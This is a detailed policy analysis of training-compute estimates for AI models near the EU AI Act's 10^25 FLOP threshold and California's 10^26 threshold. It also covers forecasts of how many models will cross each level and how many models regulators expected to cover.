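| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10^25 | Company's comparison with GPT-4, which Epoch AI adjusted upwards | GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 or less |
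| Metabrain | Aramco | 1.05 × 10^25 | 250 billion parameters, 7 trillion "data points" | The data were 5 percent smaller |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data | The true figure is 9 percent lower |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 1.12 × 10^25 | Reported cost of under €20 million | The cost was €17.8 million or less |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10 trillion tokens, a guess of 200 billion parameters | It has 167 billion parameters or fewer |

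### Developers that disclose too little

Mistral Large, which came out in February 2024, is on the list because of a newspaper report about its cost. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mistral had spent less than €20 million on training. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, suggested on X that this could have bought about 10 million hours on H100 chips from the French cloud company Scaleway, at €1.90 an hour. Epoch AI adopted the price and assumed 30 percent utilisation:

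(€20 million ÷ €1.90) × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.30 ≈ 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP

Using €20 million probably makes the estimate too high, because that figure is a ceiling on the budget. Assuming 30 percent utilisation may make it too low, since that is the bottom of the usual range and 40 percent would give 1.5 × 10^25. A large customer might also have paid less than €1.90, which would raise the estimate. Mistral Large was therefore somewhat more likely to be above the line than below it, but nobody could prove that from public information.

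The compute estimate for Aramco's Metabrain rests on an uncertain token count. The trade website Offshore Technology reported that the oil company had trained the model on seven trillion "data points" covering more than 90 years of company history, and Epoch AI counts each data point as one token. If Aramco meant sensor readings or database entries, the estimate is of little use. The EU's rules may not apply to Metabrain anyway, because Epoch AI's notes list it as unreleased and the AI Act covers only models on the EU market.

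Zhipu disclosed that it had trained GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens, but not how many parameters the model has. Epoch AI's figure of 200 billion comes from an outside estimate that cites no source. The researcher who entered it noted only that it "seems plausible to me". Zhipu's previous large model had 130 billion parameters. If GLM-4 had the same number, its training compute would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Zhipu implied that GLM-4 was larger but didn't say by how much.

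Epoch AI nevertheless rates the GLM-4 estimate as high-precision on its list, along with its estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro. The working notes call the Doubao-pro estimate speculative. Its figure of 500 billion parameters comes from a post on a Chinese investors' forum, and its figure of 8.35 trillion tokens comes from a claim that ByteDance used about a tenth of 500 terabytes of text. At least two of the nine "high-precision" models are thus on the list because of a guess about their size. The estimate for Pangu Ultra is better supported, since Epoch AI could calculate its compute from parameters and data, and Huawei also published a comparison with other models.

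### Judgement calls about Inflection's models

Inflection AI announced that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s for "~10²⁵ FLOPs". The EU's presumption applies only to models trained with more than 10^25, so it would not cover a model at exactly that figure. Epoch AI's table lists 1.001 × 10^25, but a note explains that the last digit is there because of a software quirk. Inflection-2 appears among the table's values above 10^25 only because of that digit.

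Inflection AI claimed that Inflection-2.5 nearly matched GPT-4's performance with "only 40%" of the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25, and 40 percent of that is 8.4 × 10^24, below the line. Epoch AI entered 10^25 instead, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 must have used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it outperforms that model on a range of tests.

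Inflection-2.5 could be above 10^25, especially as Inflection AI may have had a higher figure for GPT-4 in mind. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, and 40 percent of that range is 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. But a developer can also improve a model with better data or methods without using more compute, and the company's statement is the only direct evidence about Inflection-2.5's training compute. A stricter list would put it among the models that may be above 10^25.

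### Just below the line

Epoch AI's working notes include many models a little below 10^25 FLOP, and some of those estimates are just as shaky.

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1.5 | xAI | 9.3 × 10^24 | Midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between Grok-1 and Grok-2, which are a factor of ten apart |
| Reka Core | Reka AI | 8.4 × 10^24 | Assumes two months of training on 5,000 chips |
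| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 7.9 × 10^24 | Tokens and chip-hours give different results |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 7.9 × 10^24 | Little, because Alibaba published both inputs |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 7.4 × 10^24 | Test scores only; 90 percent range of 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.05 × 10^25 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 7.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and data come from a leak to CNBC |
| Cosmos 14B (video) | NVIDIA | 6.2 × 10^24 | Assumes one fifth of the compute for a family of models |

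Llama 3.1 70B is a close case even though it is well documented. Its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens give an estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta also reported 7 million H100-hours, which give 9.98 × 10^24 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, 0.2 percent below the 10^25 line. At 41 percent, the utilisation Meta measured for its 405B model, the estimate would be above the line. Epoch AI used the geometric mean of its two results, 7.9 × 10^24. For Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters, tokens and H100-hours, Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilisation and estimated 6.9 × 10^24.

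The token count is a better guide here than chip-hours, which can include interruptions and other work. By that count, the 70B models are clearly below 10^25. Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, also has 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, so the same calculation applies to it.

Whether NVIDIA's Cosmos video model exceeds 10^25 FLOP depends on its share of the compute used for the whole Cosmos family. Epoch AI estimated the family's total at 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that 10,000 H100s ran for three months, and assigned a fifth of that to the video model. A third would put it above the line. Meta put its video generator Movie Gen slightly below 10^25 FLOP, but outsiders cannot independently check that figure.

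### Larger teachers

Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with the help of Llama 4 Behemoth, for which Epoch AI gives a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token, so by the short formula either would need about 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Both are far below the line under the Commission's rule, which does not count Behemoth's own training toward their totals.

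However, the Commission does count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and a teacher as large as Behemoth can use a lot of compute. Running a model forward takes two of the six operations in the short formula. If Behemoth processed as much text for a student as it did in its own training, that would take a third of its 5.2 × 10^25 training FLOP, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the student above the line whatever its size.

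It is debatable whether this applies to Llama 4. Behemoth's predictions about existing text may not be synthetic data in the Commission's sense. Meta also trained the teacher and student models together to save compute, and it is hard to say which model's total should include a calculation that Behemoth needed anyway.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model had a larger teacher. After rumours that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its training had not involved "a larger or more expensive model" in any way. His answer did not affect the model's classification in the EU, because Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP already puts it above the threshold. For a student model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, the classification could depend on what the provider says about a teacher.

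### Reinforcement learning on a smaller base

Reasoning models can cross the 10^25 FLOP line after pre-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below it because they are small. Size is a reasonable guide to pre-training compute, but a developer can keep applying reinforcement learning to a small model for as long as it is worth the money.

If OpenAI started from a base model trained with 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o mini, another 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 10^25. That is about a third of the pre-training compute, a share that would have been extraordinary in 2024. It is much less unusual now that some developers use comparable amounts of compute for the two stages, which weakens the argument from size.

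### How many tokens would take Mistral Large 4 over the line?

Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model, has 49 billion active parameters. The short formula, turned round, gives the number of training tokens at which it would cross:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 × 10^12 tokens

Thirty-four trillion tokens is a large but plausible number. The Commission's list of reference models includes two small models trained on 36 trillion, and that much data would put Mistral Large 4 at 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. With 15.6 trillion tokens, the number used for Llama 3.1 405B, it would be at only 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

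Mistral Large 4 would cross the line with fewer training tokens if one counts all the compute the EU counts. Attention added about 8 percent to Llama's total compute, and the same addition here would lower the crossing point to 31.5 trillion tokens. If Mistral also used a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, about 26 trillion tokens would be enough. A statement that the model was trained on "more than 20 trillion" tokens would not establish whether it crossed the line. Without a confirmed token count, Mistral Large 4 belongs among the models that may be above it.

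The same calculation puts Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba's leading open-weight model of 2024, clearly below the line. With 72.7 billion parameters, it would have reached 10^25 at 22.9 trillion training tokens. Alibaba reported 18 trillion, which leaves the model 21 percent short. DeepSeek-V3, which activates only 37 billion parameters per token, would have needed 45 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore compete with much larger models while remaining far below 10^25.

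### How a provider can contest classification

A provider can use its notification to the European Commission to argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP should not count as a systemic-risk model. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct providers to file through EU SEND, a secure online platform. The longer guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2025 say the notification must describe how the provider estimated its compute and give the result to two significant figures. Two figures are too few for a very close case, since "1.0 × 10^25" could mean anything between 0.95 and 1.05 × 10^25.

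The most direct argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced ones and so lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider has to supply the evidence. It should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, for example from smaller models in the same series. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe whatever else affects capability:

- the architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of training data
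- how the provider selected the data and trained the model
- the kinds of input and output, the expected use of tools and the context length

The standard is demanding because the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. But the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25, which helps a provider close to the line.

The Commission also expects the comparison to change as the most advanced models improve. In 2023, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP had about half of GPT-4's training compute. Grok 4 used about 45 times as much compute as such a model. But a provider could not rely on that gap alone, because a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 may be far more capable than GPT-4 was. The provider would also need test scores showing that its model is well behind today's most advanced models.

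The Commission will not exclude a model from classification on the grounds that its provider has reduced the risks or plans to do so, since it considers that the risks remain and need continual attention. This position is legally contestable. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Act requires a model not only to be highly capable but also to pose a systemic risk as the law defines it, meaning a significant risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through products built on the model. They mention "near-perfect guardrails" as a possible reason a very capable model might not pose such a risk.

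Their reading fits the text of the Act, which lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold "does not present" systemic risks. The Commission's position is easier to administer, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and a company can weaken its own after the decision. Only the Court of Justice could settle which interpretation is correct.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that contests the classification must still meet the extra obligations while the Commission considers its arguments, and if the Commission rejects them, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Before a rejection, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the obligations end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially,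 as they presumably would after a major round of further training.

The Commission can designate a systemic-risk model that it discovers for itself, even if the provider never notified it, under Article 52 in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can also fine a provider that should have notified it. If the Commission designates a model below 10^25, the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, with new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

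### What the public can see

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Such a list would settle many of the cases above, but claims that one appeared in May 2026 are unconfirmed. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, online in September 2026, mentions information from providers and "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but does not mention a list or name any model.

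Other lists are easy to confuse with the missing one. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that at the end of July 2026 the Commission published the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content.

Whether a company signed the separate code of practice for general-purpose models is also weak evidence of whether it has a model above the line. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Mistral signed the code, Meta did not, and Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Amazon and Microsoft also signed, although neither had a model among Epoch AI's 33. Meta's refusal to sign does not exempt Llama 3.1 405B.

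The Commission first used its new powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers it did not name. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that requests about safety and security went to developers of some of the most advanced models, and that a separate set about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but links the figure of 30 to safety measures. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right, in which case "more than 30" is not a count of companies with systemic-risk models.

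The Commission has also had trouble getting information. In March 2026 an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share it, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). By early August a research group in Dublin had found 39 of the public training-data summaries that the Act requires and thought another 20 were missing (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

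The transition period may explain part of the silence about individual models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and that covers the released models on Epoch AI's list. Mistral Large would be three and a half years old by then. If Mistral still offered it, the company could argue that the model had long since stopped being among the most advanced. Hacker and colleagues object that the law lets a model lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even though its own risks and uses have not changed.

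## Forecasting how many models will cross each level

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will cross each threshold before 2030. Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 24. Both predicted that the number of new models crossing a fixed threshold would rise every year. As of late 2026, the forecast for 10^25 looks about right, but the forecasts for 10^26 may be too high.

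### Why a fixed threshold catches more models each year

Suppose developers release ten models every year. The largest model's training compute starts at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold each year, and the other nine models always use 1/2, 1/4, 1/10, 1/20, 1/50, 1/100, 1/200, 1/500 and 1/1,000 as much compute as the largest.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 | New models with at least a tenth of the largest run |
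|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 9.4 × 10^28 | 9 | 25 | 4 |

In the first year, a model needs two thirds of the compute of that year's largest run to cross 10^26. By the fifth year it needs about a thousandth, so nearly every new model crosses. A frontier-relative threshold, set here at a tenth of the largest run's compute, rises with the frontier, so four models cross it each year.

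The total would keep rising even if growth at the frontier slowed. If the largest run stayed at its third-year size, five more models would still cross 10^26 every year. In reality, developers also release a growing number of models each year, which raises both counts.

### Building the count up from the largest run

Epoch AI first forecasts the compute of each year's largest training run from three inputs: the money spent on hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run. At the start of 2025, a leading cluster had about $3 billion of hardware. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of the forecast's price range, that buys about 83,000 chips. If they run for 100 days at 50 percent utilisation, the total is:

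83,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.50 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This matches the lower of the two estimates for Grok-3, as expected, because the 100-day figure was based partly on Grok-3. From there, spending grows about threefold a year, computing speed per dollar 1.3-fold and run length 1.13-fold. Together, these increase training compute 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical 4.6-fold growth that the median scenario continues.

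The other three inputs determine how many models fall at each size. The researchers took the notable models from 2010 to 2024 and expressed each one's compute as a fraction of the largest run. A few models were close to the largest run, and many were far below it. The researchers adjusted this distribution to match the number of models they expected to have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. For each future year, they drew one value from the distribution for each notable model they expected and counted how many exceeded the threshold.

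Three of the six inputs differ between scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

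In the median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 is about 10 at the start of 2026 and 80 at the start of 2028. The number above 10^27 lags by about a year and exceeds 100 by 2030.

The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training in 2030, although projections for all uses of AI centre on about 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI calls the scenario plausible but unlikely. An earlier version needed even more power, so the researchers halved the $2 trillion they had first assumed for the largest cluster. They also cut the median figure from $300 billion to $200 billion.

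The median scenario's 162 models a year is also debatable. It continues the 18 percent annual growth since 2010, but the number of new notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes this decline mostly to delays in its records, because an older copy of the database showed a similar decline that began earlier. Still, a straight line fits the 2010 to 2024 data slightly better than exponential growth does. The conservative scenario uses that straight line, so it has fewer than half as many models in 2030.

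The researchers changed one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value to see which mattered most. At first, the count above 10^26 depends heavily on how many models are near the largest run, because only those models can reach the threshold. By 2030 the frontier is far above 10^26, so this input hardly matters and the total number of models matters more. The shape of the distribution matters throughout. Using the distribution from 2017 instead of the one from 2010 can change the count by up to a factor of two. Hardware efficiency and run length make little difference.

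The researchers also tested the method by using only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. Their predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when they used only data up to 2019. An error of five is tolerable in a forecast of dozens of new models a year, but it is large compared with the roughly ten models that the median scenario has above 10^26 by the start of 2026. The test extrapolated training compute directly, so it did not check whether the spending forecasts are reliable.

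### Dividing up a compute budget

Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI instead forecast the compute that the whole AI industry would use, then divided it among models.

They assume this total grows about 4.1-fold a year. They get this figure by averaging the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 with Romeo Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth, giving the forecast three times the weight. They allot 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.

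Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, each tenfold range of model sizes received about ten times as much compute as the range below it. Under this pattern, about 90 percent of the compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest run and 9 percent to the next range down. The simulation adds models to each range until that range's compute is used up, and is repeated 1,000 times.

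A range with ten times the compute of another, and models ten times as large, contains about the same number of models, which explains much of the result. The forecast has about 15 new models a year in the top range, and the frontier rises by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so the number of new models above a fixed threshold should grow by about nine each year. The medians for 10^25 grow by 8 to 10 a year, from 22 new models in 2025 to 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years.

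The most uncertain input is the largest run's share of all training compute. GPT-3 took 46 percent of the compute for models released in 2020, but Google's Minerva, the largest of 2022, took only 15 percent. Kumar and Manning let the share range from 5 to 50 percent. With the same budget, a 5 percent share allows about ten times as many models in each size range as a 50 percent share, although the models are smaller.

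The forecast also depends on how compute is split between training and other uses. If training gets 70 to 90 percent of all compute, as in one alternative model, the median count above 10^25 at the end of 2028 rises from 165 to 221, and the count above 10^26 rises from 81 to 105.

The median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals running from 6 to 35. The same calculation gives 31 for 2024. According to the database, the largest model that year was GPT-4o, which used less compute than Gemini Ultra had in 2023. When total compute grows but the largest run does not, more developers can get close to it, so the count stays steady only while the largest run keeps growing.

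Kumar and Manning's 90 percent intervals for 2020 through 2023 contained every observed count. This is weak support for their method, because they had fitted it to data from those same years. Their estimate for the end of 2024 is a better test, because they left that year out of the fit. They estimated 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI's list had 24. However, Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

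### What the forecasts count

The medians are easiest to compare on the same dates. Brackets give the 90 percent intervals.

| Start of | Above 10^26, Epoch AI | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 7 (3–11) | 45 (32–64) |
| 2027 | 30 | 24 (12–38) | 77 (51–119) |
| 2028 | 80 | 47 (27–81) | 117 (76–201) |
| 2029 | – | 81 (45–148) | 165 (103–306) |
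| 2030 | 235 | – | – |

The forecasts agree fairly well until 2027 and then diverge, probably because Kumar and Manning assume slower growth and a smaller share for training. Both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their early agreement is not independent confirmation. Neither forecast counts the models that any particular law covers. Both include models available only in China, for example, and leave out versions that other companies have modified.

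Both forecasts extrapolate from notable models with specific compute estimates, which are only part of the total. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought at least 324 models were above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific estimate, so the true total at 10^23 could be about four times as high as the forecasts would imply.

Epoch AI warns of a similar gap for any threshold two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP will be that far below the frontier by 2030, and a fourfold correction would raise the count from 235 models to more than 900, which is probably too many. A model is notable if it cost more than $1 million to train, and Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for a 10^26 FLOP run was $70 million. Even if computing speed per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year until 2030, such a run will still cost well over $1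 million. A 10^23 FLOP run can cost less than that, which is one reason so many models at that level are not notable. At 10^26, the count would mostly miss models whose existence or training compute the developer had kept secret.

### Checking the forecasts against 2026

The forecast for 10^25 is roughly on course. Epoch AI had found 33 models above that level by mid-2025, and extrapolating at two more a month gives about 45 by the end of the year, which matches the median forecast.

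The forecasts were for seven or ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but there are only three known candidates: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.5 probably belongs with them. In a later study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30 percent utilisation, that gives a range of 9 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the range is above 10^26, although the estimate from test scores was only 6.4 × 10^25.

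Four models would be near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11. A few undisclosed models could make up the difference. No public list is complete enough to test the forecasts of 24 or 30 models for the end of 2026.

The size of the largest run is easier to check. If it had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, it would have reached about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. In September 2026, an Epoch AI page still listed Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. The page may be partly out of date, since it also gives a smaller database size than Epoch AI's other pages. If no larger run had taken place, average growth since GPT-3 would have fallen to about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI (2026) nevertheless kept its estimate of fivefold growth a year since 2020 in a November update.

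The clearest sign of slower growth comes from the best-performing models. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training, but new reinforcement-learning methods then let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get a similar result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training.

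Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times GPT-4's compute. Developers could therefore advance the state of the art without adding to the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. According to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be "much bigger".

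Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, later training that began at a hundredth of the pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI also acknowledged that shortages of good training data and of tasks for reinforcement learning could keep growth slow.

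Spending on hardware has continued to grow. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary cost about $35 billion. That is already more than the conservative scenario allows for 2030, though the figure may include buildings and power equipment, which the scenario leaves out. By November, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known data centre had computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At the utilisation Meta achieved with Llama, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4.

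Kumar and Manning's assumption that 40 percent of compute goes to training released models looks high, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a 40 percent share for training released models would have left less than 10 percent for inference. Their assumption that AI companies' total compute will grow 4.1-fold a year may also be too high. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so AI companies would have to keep taking a larger share of the world's chips to grow that fast.

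Longer runs can keep increasing training compute for only a little while. Epoch AI finds that frontier language models' training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that, a developer would usually do better to wait for newer chips and methods, so further growth in compute would have to come from using more or faster chips.

Slower growth in the compute used for individual training runs would affect the count of models above 10^26 FLOP much more than the count above 10^25. If a developer trains its next model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^26, the model falls below California's threshold but stays above the EU's.

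## How many models regulators expected to cover and how many they cover

Officials and their advisers have mostly said how many companies a threshold would cover, while outside researchers have mostly counted models. The two counts differ widely in the EU, where about a dozen developers account for nearly three times as many models. The American estimates were so wide or vague that almost any outcome would fit them.

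### The European Union

In December 2024, the European Commission wrote in a Q&A that "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models, and that this might change. It kept the phrase when it updated the Q&A in March 2025. The description was already loose, since Epoch AI lists 24 models above 10^25 FLOP through the end of 2024.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that describes one way to comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. In a statement that accompanied the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the expert chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it wrote that they had assumed "about 5-15 providers" would be subject to these obligations, and that they had repeatedly told the AI Office so.

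The chairs based this range on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is tied to the most advanced models, and on their reasoning that few companies work at that level. They did not base it on a count of models above 10^25, so it partly reflects their view of whom the law should cover.

The chairs' range also fitted Epoch AI's list from the same summer, which has 33 models from 12 developers. The list is global, and some of its models were probably not on the EU market, but every reasonable way of shortening it leaves the number of developers within the range.

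| What one leaves out of the list | Models left | Developers left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 12 |
| The ten speculative entries | 23 | 12 |
| The six models estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 or less | 27 | 9 |
| Aramco's Metabrain and Llama 4 Behemoth, both unreleased | 31 | 11 |
| Those two and the four Chinese models | 27 | 8 |
| Those six, and o1 and o3 as versions of GPT-4o | 25 | 8 |
| Everything except the high-precision estimates | 9 | 7 |

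The fifth and sixth rows assume that none of the Chinese models was available in the EU, which may be wrong for some of them. The list may also be incomplete, because Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. If these included models from four more developers, the worldwide total would be 16 developers.

The number of models grew faster than the number of developers because companies that stay at the frontier release new models every year. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had 19 of the 33 models, an average of about six each, and the other nine companies had 14.

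The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates for all three as speculative. Few would doubt that these models were among the most advanced of mid-2025, but outsiders could not show from published figures that any of them had crossed 10^25.

The chairs were more worried about later years. They thought 10^25 may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. But they warned that it might soon cover more than the most advanced models, because some estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is a little slower, reaching 165 models at the start of 2029 and passing 200 during that year if the trend continued.

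These totals include every model ever trained above the threshold, even if its developer has withdrawn it. The number of new models is a better measure of how much new work a regulator gets each year. In the same forecast, that number rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months, which is close to the forecast of 32 for all of 2026. He added that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

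Whether the chairs' range still holds in autumn 2026 depends on how many of the new models come from new companies. In mid-2025 there were 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, the 45 models forecast for the start of 2026 would have come from 16 developers, just outside the range. But the ratio has probably risen since mid-2025, because established companies keep releasing models, so the number of developers may well still be 15 or lower.

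According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, "most of the relevant providers" have, as of 2026, signed the code and are carrying it out. The page doesn't give the number of relevant providers, though the AI Office must have at least a rough list of them to write "most". Nobody can work out the number from the signatures either, since they are a poor guide to who has a model above the threshold.

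### The federal reporting rule in the United States

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to implement the reporting requirement of Executive Order 14110. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It also wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing the count by Rahman, Owen and You.

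The estimate is hard to check because it combines the thresholds for models and clusters. A company could have been subject to the rule for owning a fast enough cluster, even if it had never trained a large model. The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit speed, or about 50,000 at 8-bit speed. For models alone, the lower end of the range was correct as far as outsiders knew, since Epoch AI had found no model above 10^26 operations by October 2024.

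The bureau knew more than outsiders did because in January 2024 it had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. It treats the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which also allowed it to demand them. It may have chosen a range as wide as zero to 15 to avoid revealing those answers, or because it was unsure who owned large clusters. A range that wide is difficult to get wrong, but it would have been of little use to anyone deciding how many analysts to hire.

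Under the proposed rule, companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10^26 that was under way or planned to start within six months. The government's count would therefore have been ahead of the public one. A report due in mid-October 2024 would have covered plans up to mid-April 2025, a period that includes the release of Grok-3. The bureau might then have had a report from xAI while the public count was still zero.

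President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the rule. If the order had stayed in force, the model threshold would have covered one to three developers by mid-2025: xAI, perhaps Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, and perhaps OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

The bureau estimated that the paperwork would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. The bureau expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, but noted that updates to the thresholds might limit the increase.

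### California and its revenue condition

California's legislators described the companies they wanted to cover mainly by their spending. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the bill's author, who said the bill applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations and were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" to train the most advanced models. The sponsors added that it would not burden smaller companies.

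Legislators may have expected the law to cover more models than it does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists o3, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. At least two of the four seem to fall outside the bill's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic has reportedly said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model. DeepSeek made R1 from DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula, about a thirtieth of California's threshold.

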